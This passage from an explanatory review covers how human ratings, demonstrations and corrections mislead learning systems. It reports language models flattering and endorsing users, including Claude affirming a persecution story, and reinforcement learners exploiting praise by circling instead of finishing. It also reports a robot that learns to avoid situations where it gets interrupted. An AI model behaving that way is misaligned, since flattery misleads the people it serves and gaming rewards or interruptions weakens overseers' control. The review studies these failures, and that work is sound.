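Percentage points are correct. The counts are in a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, while the models averaged 87%, a gap of 48 points. A 49% relative increase would have brought the models only to about 58%. The 49 seems to be an average of the gaps for the paper's three sets of prompts, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

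These percentages leave out replies that took no clear position, which made up more than half of each model's replies to general requests and 68% of people's. Across all replies in the preprint's data, the endorsement rate was about 25% for the models and 12% for people. Two of the models, Mistral 7B and Qwen, endorsed users about as rarely as people did. The relative difference in criticism was larger, with people disapproving of the user's actions in 19% of their replies and the models in about 3%.

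Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive replies that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

People who got approving replies felt more strongly that they were right (by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chat) and were less willing to make amends (by 28%, 21% and 10%). In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving replies. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

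Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the flattering system more. In the live chat, people were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. Some described it as objective or fair, about as often as people described the disapproving system that way.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chat, the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified, whatever they had done. The experiments therefore can't separate the effects of flattery and criticism. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right.

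These limitations matter less for training, because a developer who used the ratings as a reward would still reward the flattering system. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, but the amplification Shapira and colleagues described could turn even a modest preference among users into a strong tendency in the model.

### When users notice the harm

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that users' ratings depend on whether they realize something has gone wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, using an automated classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's story of persecution or wrote their messages to a partner word for word.

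Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and those conversations often contained signs of regret, such as a user wishing they had never sent a message that Claude wrote. Similarly, the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study rated the chatbot lower only once they knew what they had bought. A user who adopts a false belief may never learn that it is false.

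Even the most common kind of severe case, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better answers.

The researchers also used an Anthropic reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This did not substantially change the share of answers that could disempower the user. So a reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in users' clicks, but this one didn't correct the behaviour either.

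### What users know that raters don't

Users can often tell whether the code ran, whether the advice suited their situation and what they meant by the question. A hired rater has to guess, and the guidelines cover only what the company thought to ask about. Han and colleagues found that their reward model accurately predicted how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten versions not trained on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later, though this doesn't show that the assistant had helped them.

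Complaints may be more useful than praise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean the answer was good or just pleasant to read. Users can also explain the fault in a written complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such complaints help models fix errors the models miss on their own, even though AI judges often fail to credit the correction. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the GPT-4o release, when it recognised the problem its tests had missed.

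## How do human demonstrations teach errors?

A policy can learn to fail from someone who did the task perfectly. Copying demonstrations does avoid one problem with ratings and clicks, which fail when a policy finds outputs that win approval without deserving it, because a policy that copies isn't trained to win approval. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, software records what a demonstrator saw and did at each moment, then trains the policy to predict the action from the view.

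### Small slips that add up

A steering mistake changes what a car's camera shows next, whereas mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one. Good drivers keep near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of getting back from the edge. If a policy trained to copy them drifts there, it has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error.

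Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical bounds. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the chance that the policy π acts differently from the expert π* in a situation the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total cost. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

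The bound grows with the square of T because the first error can come at any of the T steps and can cause errors at every later step. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out an error at every step.

Now suppose the error rate is 1% in the situations the policy gets *itself* into, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound becomes

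$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With u = 1, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 1. The policy may predict the expert no better than before, but its error rate now applies to the situations it will encounter.

These are worst cases. A policy that never recovers from its first slip would get about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, and cutting the slip rate to one in a thousand would reduce that to about 5.

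Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A policy cloned from the person's laps kept falling off, and adding more laps didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never covered what to do when standing right against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. Neither expert had done anything wrong. The recordings lacked recoveries, and more of the same recordings still lacked them. (The researchers' remedy, DAgger, asks the expert to label the situations the learner gets into.)

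Later work softened this result for some tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed cloning with the logarithmic penalty that most modern systems use. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the policy and the expert differ at least once in a run is the same whichever of them is in control, because the two runs are identical until the first difference. A policy that rarely departs from a complete demonstration will therefore rarely differ from the expert when it acts by itself. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

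This requires that the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The expert must also be consistent, and people usually aren't. When the expert's choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that doubling the length of a task can quadruple the number of demonstrations needed, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game found no penalty for longer tasks, but the expert was a trained program.

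Theoretical results for robots have become less encouraging. A language model can choose exactly the word that a person chose, but a robot arm can only come close to the demonstrated joint angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these tiny differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and faultless and the machine would settle down if left alone. The result applies when the copied policy is also smooth and always responds the same way to the same situation.

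The proof uses two machines that the learner can't tell apart by studying the demonstrations. Each machine has an expert whose actions stabilise it but would destabilise the other. A policy that closely matches the demonstrations will destabilise one of the machines. In a simulation of such a system, cloned policies eventually did worse than sending the machine random signals or no signals at all.

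The example was built to be hard, and the researchers also found remedies. In simulation, the error fell when the robot's policy committed to several actions at a time (action chunking) or drew its actions from a more complex distribution, as some popular policies do. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough, so a robot may learn more from a demonstrator who strays a little and recovers than from one who never strays. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops action chunking and widely spread demonstrations as remedies.

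### The brake light

A cloned policy can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. But on the road, the light doesn't come on until the policy brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

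Testing on recordings wouldn't catch this. Suppose, for example, that a driver brakes once every 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames at a time, and the brake light lags one frame behind the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong for one frame when braking starts and one when it ends, so it predicts 99.8% of frames correctly, but a car following it would never brake.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated control tasks by showing the policy its own previous action. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this information either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but played worse.

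In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a driving policy that received the car's recent path was better at predicting driving it hadn't seen in training than a policy that didn't receive the path. But when the two policies drove, the one with the path covered 46% less distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

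The demonstrator makes no mistake here either. The recording includes both the cause of the person's action and an effect of it, and the learning method cannot tell them apart. More recordings of ordinary driving mostly repeat the same correlation. Human demonstrations add this failure when compared with trial and error that rewards safe driving, because a policy trained that way would lose reward each time it failed to brake.

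As a remedy, the researchers trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking the expert about a few situations or by trying policies out. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of features. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses data on where people look as a clue to what mattered to them.

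Hiding information can also make a policy worse, though. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that giving robot policies a memory of recent steps greatly improved them. On a task where two robot arms pass a hammer between them, success rose from 17% to 71%. People act partly on what they remember, so for these tasks the history probably contained some of the real causes of the demonstrators' actions. But adding joint and velocity readings cut the success of some policies by 49% to 88%, which the researchers suspected was overfitting to details the tasks didn't need.

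### Answers without grounds

The demonstrator may also have information that the learner lacks. Suppose someone writing example answers for a language model is asked where a place called Benedict is, and correctly writes "Hubbard County". Before this training, the model's answers to the question included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The model may memorise the new answer, but it may also learn to name a specific location even when it has no information about the place in the question.

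Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on a version of Google's PaLM 2. The questions and answers came from a database, which stood in for a well-informed human demonstrator. The team sampled 170 answers from the model to each question and counted the fact as unfamiliar if none was right. They then trained copies of the model on equally large sets of examples and tested them on questions that weren't in the training data.

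| Facts in the training examples | Accuracy when training stopped at the best point | Accuracy after training until the model had learned every example | Accuracy on the most familiar test facts, at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model always got them right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Model sometimes got them right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unfamiliar | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

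(The "always" and "sometimes" refer to the model's top answer under different prompts.)

After long training on unfamiliar facts, the model got almost half of the most familiar ones wrong. The harm came late because the model took much longer to learn unfamiliar examples than familiar ones. When training stopped early, it had learned few of the unfamiliar examples, and removing them from a mixed set made almost no difference. In a linear fit to the results, learning unfamiliar facts that made up a tenth of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question by about 0.3 points. For instance, examples about where places are could make the model worse at questions about who founded a company.

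The team then took a training set in which half the answers were unfamiliar and replaced those answers with "I don't know". With the original answers and early stopping, the model got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. With the replacements, it answered 59% of questions and got 62% of those right, so overall it got 36% right, got 22% wrong and left 41% unanswered. It gave somewhat fewer correct answers but less than half as many wrong ones, and extended training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

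Gekhman and colleagues treated wrong answers as a proxy for made-up ones, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the model learned to bluff or whether the new facts disrupted old ones. Work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests that disruption is part of the cause, since newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gekhman's study also tested only one model, on short factual questions. Its practical lesson has still spread. According to the paper, the developers of Llama 3 kept their training examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

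Here the person's answer is correct and accurately recorded, but it doesn't suit the model being trained. The same answer can be a good example for one model and a bad one for another. Adding more examples that are unfamiliar to the model increases the harm if training continues until the model has learned them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on a well-informed demonstrator. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The paper proves that a model fitted to text will get some of these facts wrong even if every sentence in the text is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

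Later training could teach the model to admit that it has no answer. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who choose models by their test scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop penalising uncertainty.

The two explanations are compatible. Gekhman's comparison holds the model and the type of question fixed, so it is good evidence that unfamiliar examples add errors under long training. Kalai's account explains why models make things up before they see any such examples, and why selecting examples carefully wouldn't stop them.

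### Copied superstitions

Kalai's proof assumes that the training text is true, but real text contains errors. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework used by Kalai and a colleague defined a fact as whatever the source documents contain. By that definition, a model that repeats a common superstition isn't hallucinating, because it has faithfully copied its human demonstrators' mistake.

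*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of them. With the most helpful instructions tested, GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

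The researchers wanted questions that were hard for GPT-3, so they wrote a set, dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they didn't filter this way. The 58% therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use, and some of its failures may have come from odd phrasing. But phrasing probably doesn't explain the whole trend with model size, because larger models did better than smaller ones on questions that had the same wording pattern but didn't involve misconceptions.

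In this case the errors do come from the people who wrote the text, and training on more of the same text only makes the model reproduce them more closely. These models are now very old, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human or AI preferences has since reduced common misconceptions. Human judgments have therefore removed some of the errors that models learned from human writing, although Sharma's experiments showed that such judgments can also reward agreement with a user's misconception.

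### Six operators and one nut

Robot demonstrations can be inconsistent even when none is wrong. Mandlekar and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator, who controlled a simulated robot remotely, and another 300 from six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced). In the Square task, the robot has to put a square nut on a rod.

| Demonstrations of Square | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
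|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from all six | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 from the two best of the six | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Those 100 plus 100 from the two worst | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Both plain cloning and cloning with memory did better with 200 demonstrations from one skilled person than with 300 from a mixed group. But adding the worst operators' demonstrations to the best operators' made plain cloning worse and cloning with memory better, so whether poor demonstrations do harm also depends on the learning method.

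Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used the same recordings to work out what was wrong with the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. On Square, a policy needed 1.55 times as many of them to reach the same success rate. Most of the gap arose because the operators took nearly twice as long, the policies copied their pace, and the test stopped after 25 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11. On a second task, moving a can between bins, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so those demonstrations had other faults too.

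Mixing the groups also made the demonstrations less useful. A set with equal numbers from each group needed 13% more demonstrations than each group's separate value would suggest, and extra time didn't reduce this. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixed set succeeded 47% of the time, against 52% for policies trained only on the inexperienced pair. Even with the two experienced operators, policies trained on just one of them did better at 40 demonstrations than policies trained on both.

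One likely reason is that people solve the same problem differently. If one operator goes left around an obstacle and another goes right, the average goes straight into it. Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies that could predict only one action did much worse on the six operators' data, by as much as 58% on the hammer task. But Guo and colleagues still measured a drop in performance with policies that could represent several options at once, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

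Adding 40 demonstrations from the inexperienced operators to 40 from the experienced ones still helped, but only about as much as adding 18 more from the experienced ones. The inexperienced operators also worked more slowly, so Guo and colleagues calculate that hiring them to give demonstrations would save money only if their hourly pay were below about a quarter of the experienced operators'.

### Throwing demonstrations away

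If some demonstrations do harm, a smaller set may train a better policy. *Learning from the Best* (2026) keeps the smoothest movements, on the grounds that skilled people move smoothly. On the hammer task, training on 50 of the 300 demonstrations gave a 16% higher success rate than training on all of them. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by estimated quality. On the Square and can tasks, removing the lowest-ranked demonstrations left a set of higher average quality than removing those ranked lowest by two rival methods. *COBALT* (2026) collected 6,746 demonstrations from people using smartphones, kept those with shorter paths, and trained policies that succeeded on most of its tasks.

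Smoothness and path length describe how a demonstration looks, which can be a poor guide to what it teaches. In the real-robot experiments in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the demonstrations worth removing were lower-quality ones in the first task, ones that used sliding in the second, and ones with a misleading correlation in the third. Some filters therefore estimate how much each demonstration changes the trained policy's behaviour. One of them, *CUPID* (2025), can remove demonstrations that contain a misleading correlation, so it also partly remedies causal confusion. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a related method and reports success rates up to 30% higher on real robots than with filters that compare only situations and actions.

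Sometimes a demonstration shows the right movement but has the wrong label, such as the instruction for a different task. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared ways of dealing with such errors on a real robot. Training on all the demonstrations gave an average success rate of 73.8%. Removing the ones its method flagged raised this to 78.8%, and correcting their labels raised it to 90.0%. Removal also discarded useful examples of movement, and success at placing objects was only 40% afterwards. Removing demonstrations with a rival filter gave 67.5%, worse than not filtering, but using that filter to correct labels gave 85.0%.

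## Why do corrections given during learning mislead the learner?

A person who watches a policy learn can correct it when it meets situations that the recordings don't contain, by praising or scolding it, taking over the controls or pushing a robot's arm. These corrections can mislead the policy because software has to turn each one into a change in the policy, and the rule it uses often doesn't match what the person meant.

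### Praise for walking in circles

Reinforcement learning usually treats praise as a reward to collect. Suppose someone is training a virtual dog to walk down a path to a house four steps away. The trainer gives it 1 point for each step towards the house and takes away half a point for each step back. The round ends when the dog enters the house or has taken ten steps.

Walking straight to the house earns 4 points. Stepping back and then forward again earns half a point each time, so a dog that does this three times on the way earns 5.5. With no limit on steps, the dog would earn the most by never going in.

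Most learners count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a dog one step from the house, going in is worth 1 point, and stepping back and forth forever is worth

$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

This comes to 0.39 when γ is 0.7, 2.1 when γ is 0.9, and 24.6 when γ is 0.99. A far-sighted dog, with γ at 0.99, would therefore go in only if arriving earned about 25 times as much praise as an ordinary step. If people scolded as strongly as they praised, they would remove the incentive for this particular loop, but people who are trying to tell the dog "yes, that way" have no reason to balance praise and scolding.

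Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people avoid such loops. They used a nine-tile grid with the start in one corner, a house in the opposite corner, a path along two sides and four garden tiles that the dog was supposed to avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, and responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. The participants also judged whether a dog would like various mixtures of reward and punishment. Based on those judgments, 36 of the 39 gave feedback that would reward a dog for going round in circles. One loop went along the path, through the garden and back to the start. It earned an average of 1.2 points, on a scale where treats were worth 1.

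In three further experiments, 540 people trained a virtual dog or child controlled by one of six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. They started with many possible target behaviours and favoured those that fitted the praise and scolding. All six learned to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reached the house consistently. The four reward-maximising algorithms exploited the praise for walking on the path.

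When a learner exploited people's praise for ordinary steps, they didn't reduce that praise, and in two of the experiments they gave some of these learners slightly more of it. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward were harder to train.

A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival and punished steps backwards or into the garden did better than step-by-step praise, and it taught all six algorithms. The praise therefore added a failure that a programmer could have avoided by writing a reward in a few lines.

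Treating feedback as evidence assumes that people are judging whether each move is correct. In the first experiment, 16 people seemed to base their feedback instead on which tile the dog had reached, so they also praised dogs for walking the wrong way along the path. The evidence-based learners handled this variety in feedback in a nine-tile grid, where there were few behaviours to choose from.

### More praise than blame

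*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found the same loops in other tasks and linked them to people's tendency to praise more than they scold. Of the 46 people who had trained a program to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a steep hill, 45 gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs couldn't clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers still gave them more praise than blame.

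Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to the feedback from each of the 19 car trainers, then trained new policies on these models with different discount factors (γ). All 19 policies got the worst possible score with γ at 1, and 18 did with γ at 0.99. The policies earned more predicted praise as their driving got worse. In a live experiment, people trained a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop that would keep a far-sighted robot from finishing.

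The simplest remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the learner considers only the praise it expects for its next action. This works if people's praise for an action already reflects where the action leads. But the person then has to teach every step, because the learner gets no information about the goal.

Knox and Stone also tried sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water and counting the rewards from the next round too, so that finishing no longer ended the praise. Robots with γ at 0.99 then learned the route about as reliably as short-sighted ones, and they also learned something about the goal. Of the 19 that learned the route, 18 could find the water from each of ten cells off it. When the researchers blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while none of the robots with γ below 0.9 did.

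This remedy assumes that the software can keep re-estimating the value of every cell, which is impractical in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updates cells near the robot, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect the bias towards praise caused the delay. Unvisited cells start with a value of zero, so if most feedback is positive, the software rates familiar places above unexplored ones.

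In the live experiment where the task ended at the water, most people training the most far-sighted robots gave more blame than praise. This may be the adaptation that Ho and colleagues didn't find, though a robot going in circles also gives people more to scold. Ho and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing the praise people gave for the same correct steps.

### Praise for improvement

People also judge an action by what they have come to expect from the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden tiles. The dog's behaviour was pre-programmed. In the third round, every dog took a safe but slow route, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave on the first step.

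| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the same step (−50 to +50) |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden tiles | +9.8 |
| Took the safe but slow route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People tended to praise the first dog for taking the slow route, which was an improvement for that dog, and to scold the other two for the same step. A learner that treats feedback as a fixed reward would learn from the first dog's training that the slow route was the goal. If a trainer then started scolding the learner for the slow route to encourage the fast one, the learner would have only contradictory data about the same action.

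Fading praise causes a related mistake. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated it on a small wheeled robot using TAMER, Knox and Stone's short-sighted learning method. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the reward for staying still below its estimate for driving.

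Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour, known as the advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action should get feedback of about +5 while the learner almost always picks the worst action, but about −5 once it almost always picks the best. COACH makes an action more likely after praise, less likely after blame, and changes nothing without feedback, so the trainer can gradually stop praising the robot without it unlearning anything.

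COACH taught the wheeled robot all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER taught it three. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked. COACH assumes that the trainer has an accurate idea of the learner's current policy, but the trainer can only estimate that policy by watching.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can also settle on the wrong behaviour because it leaves out the discount factor. The paper proved that, with some technical exceptions, a corrected version improves until it reaches at least a local optimum under three styles of feedback: immediate reward, right-or-wrong verdicts and comparisons with current behaviour. The proof assumes that the trainer uses one style consistently, so it doesn't cover someone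 who starts with verdicts and drifts into praising improvement.

### Late feedback and silence

People react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after what they are judging. The wheeled robot picked an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more choices before the feedback arrived. If the robot turned towards the ball and then drifted past it, praise for the turn could reinforce the drift. COACH credited the action from six choices earlier and spread some of the credit further back. TAMER spread the credit evenly over the whole 0.2-to-0.8-second window. Both methods assume that the person's reaction time is known and fairly steady, but people probably react more slowly to moves they find hard to judge.

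A trainer's silence can mean different things. *Learning Something from Nothing* points out that a learner that gets no response can tell it has avoided blame, but not whether another action would have earned praise. Some trainers respond only to mistakes, so their silence means approval, while others praise correct moves and let mistakes pass. A learner that treats silence as zero reward will misread both. The algorithms in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* account for the trainer's strategy when they interpret feedback. Interpreting silence correctly can make learning significantly faster, but these algorithms depend on the trainer having a recognisable strategy.

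But strategies change during training, and people tend to give less feedback as it goes on. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, a pre-programmed dog improved and then performed perfectly for a simulated week. People's praise for its ordinary steps fell from around 0.9 to around 0.4. They may have been satisfied, tired, or both. A reward-maximising learner would lower its estimate of the right steps' value. COACH would leave the policy unchanged, which is right if the trainer is satisfied but leaves any remaining mistakes in place if the trainer has stopped paying attention.

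### Steering from the passenger seat

Instead of scoring an action, a person can show the learner what it should have done. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed as a remedy for compounding error, does this in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the person's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat from step 2.

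The data then includes the edge of the road as well as the middle. In the kart game, where cloned policies kept falling off the track, DAgger eventually produced a policy that stayed on.

Step 3 is easy for a planning program but hard for a person. A driver normally turns the wheel a little, sees how the car responds and adjusts. When the policy is steering, turning the wheel does nothing, so the driver may keep turning it further. The software records the exaggerated angle as the right answer, and the learner learns to turn sharply when the car drifts slightly.

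In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that people are likely to give worse labels when they aren't fully in control, because the vehicle seems to lag behind their commands. In their method, the person decides when to take over and has full control until they hand it back. The software learns from what they do during that time. This assumes that the person notices trouble in time and can get out of it.

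### The seconds before a takeover

Takeovers create a new problem if the software also learns from the robot's own actions and treats them as correct unless the person steps in. Suppose a robot that picks ten actions a second is inserting a plug and starts to miss the socket. The person takes 1.5 seconds to notice and grab the controls, then spends 3 seconds fixing the mistake. The software records 15 bad actions as approved, along with 30 corrections, and the robot may learn to begin with the bad approach.

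Discarding the last two seconds before every takeover would solve the problem in this case, but it assumes that the mistake began in those two seconds. If the robot had picked up the plug the wrong way round a minute earlier, that action would still count as approved.

The person's actions during a takeover may also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) studies humanoid robots, whose bodies and hands are hard to control remotely. People often take over when the robot is close to failing, and a policy that copies what they do can pick up their hesitations and errors. ROVE instead learns to estimate how valuable different parts of the experience are, including experience from other kinds of robot, and uses these estimates to improve the policy. On difficult tasks with real robots, it outperformed other methods of learning from experience and kept improving over several rounds of takeovers.

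*BEE* (2026) builds on the observation that people's corrections are reliable in some dimensions of movement and variable in others. For example, someone inserting a plug might always hold it at the same angle but approach from a different side each time. BEE predicts how consistent corrections are in each dimension, then keeps the policy close to them where they are consistent and uses reinforcement learning to search for something better where they vary.

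In tests on three real-world tasks and one simulated task, with the same amount of new data for each method, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real tasks. This is good evidence that imperfect corrections can be very useful to a learner that doesn't treat them all as equally reliable. But consistency only protects against random error, so if people consistently correct towards the wrong angle, BEE will hold the policy close to that angle.

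### A push that says too much

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table and the person pushes it down. The push lowers the cup by 20 centimetres but also tilts it by 10 degrees. A common learning rule describes each path by a list of features Φ, such as height and tilt, and adjusts the weight w that the reward gives to each one:

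$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\text{pushed path}) - \Phi(\text{original path})]$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Both features changed, so both weights change, and the learner concludes that the person wants the cup low *and* tilted. They then have to correct the tilt, which may disturb the height again. The error comes from how hard it is to push a jointed arm in exactly one direction.

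In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) had the robot infer which single feature a person most likely meant to change with a push, and update only that feature. People in their user study taught the robot better this way, especially when several features needed correcting. The method assumes that each push is meant to correct one feature, so someone who deliberately corrects two at once will have to push again.

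Learning from corrections also assumes that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose the person pushes the cup away from a laptop, but the robot represents only height and tilt. It will attribute the push to height or tilt and learn something irrelevant. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate how well any of its features could explain a correction, and learn less when none fitted. This prevents the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn about the laptop.

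### When the robot learns from being stopped

Stopping a robot can change what it learns even if the person doesn't mean it as feedback. The main example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. The rewards are correct because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it inside. If half its attempts at carrying end this way, carrying earns an average of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even on dry days.

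Deleting the interrupted attempts from the data may replace one bias with another. For instance, if people stop a robot whenever it gets too close to a cliff, the remaining data will show only approaches that ended well.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy and not as something that happens in its environment. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action by adding the immediate reward r to the estimated value of what comes next. Two standard ones differ in which next action they count:

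$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

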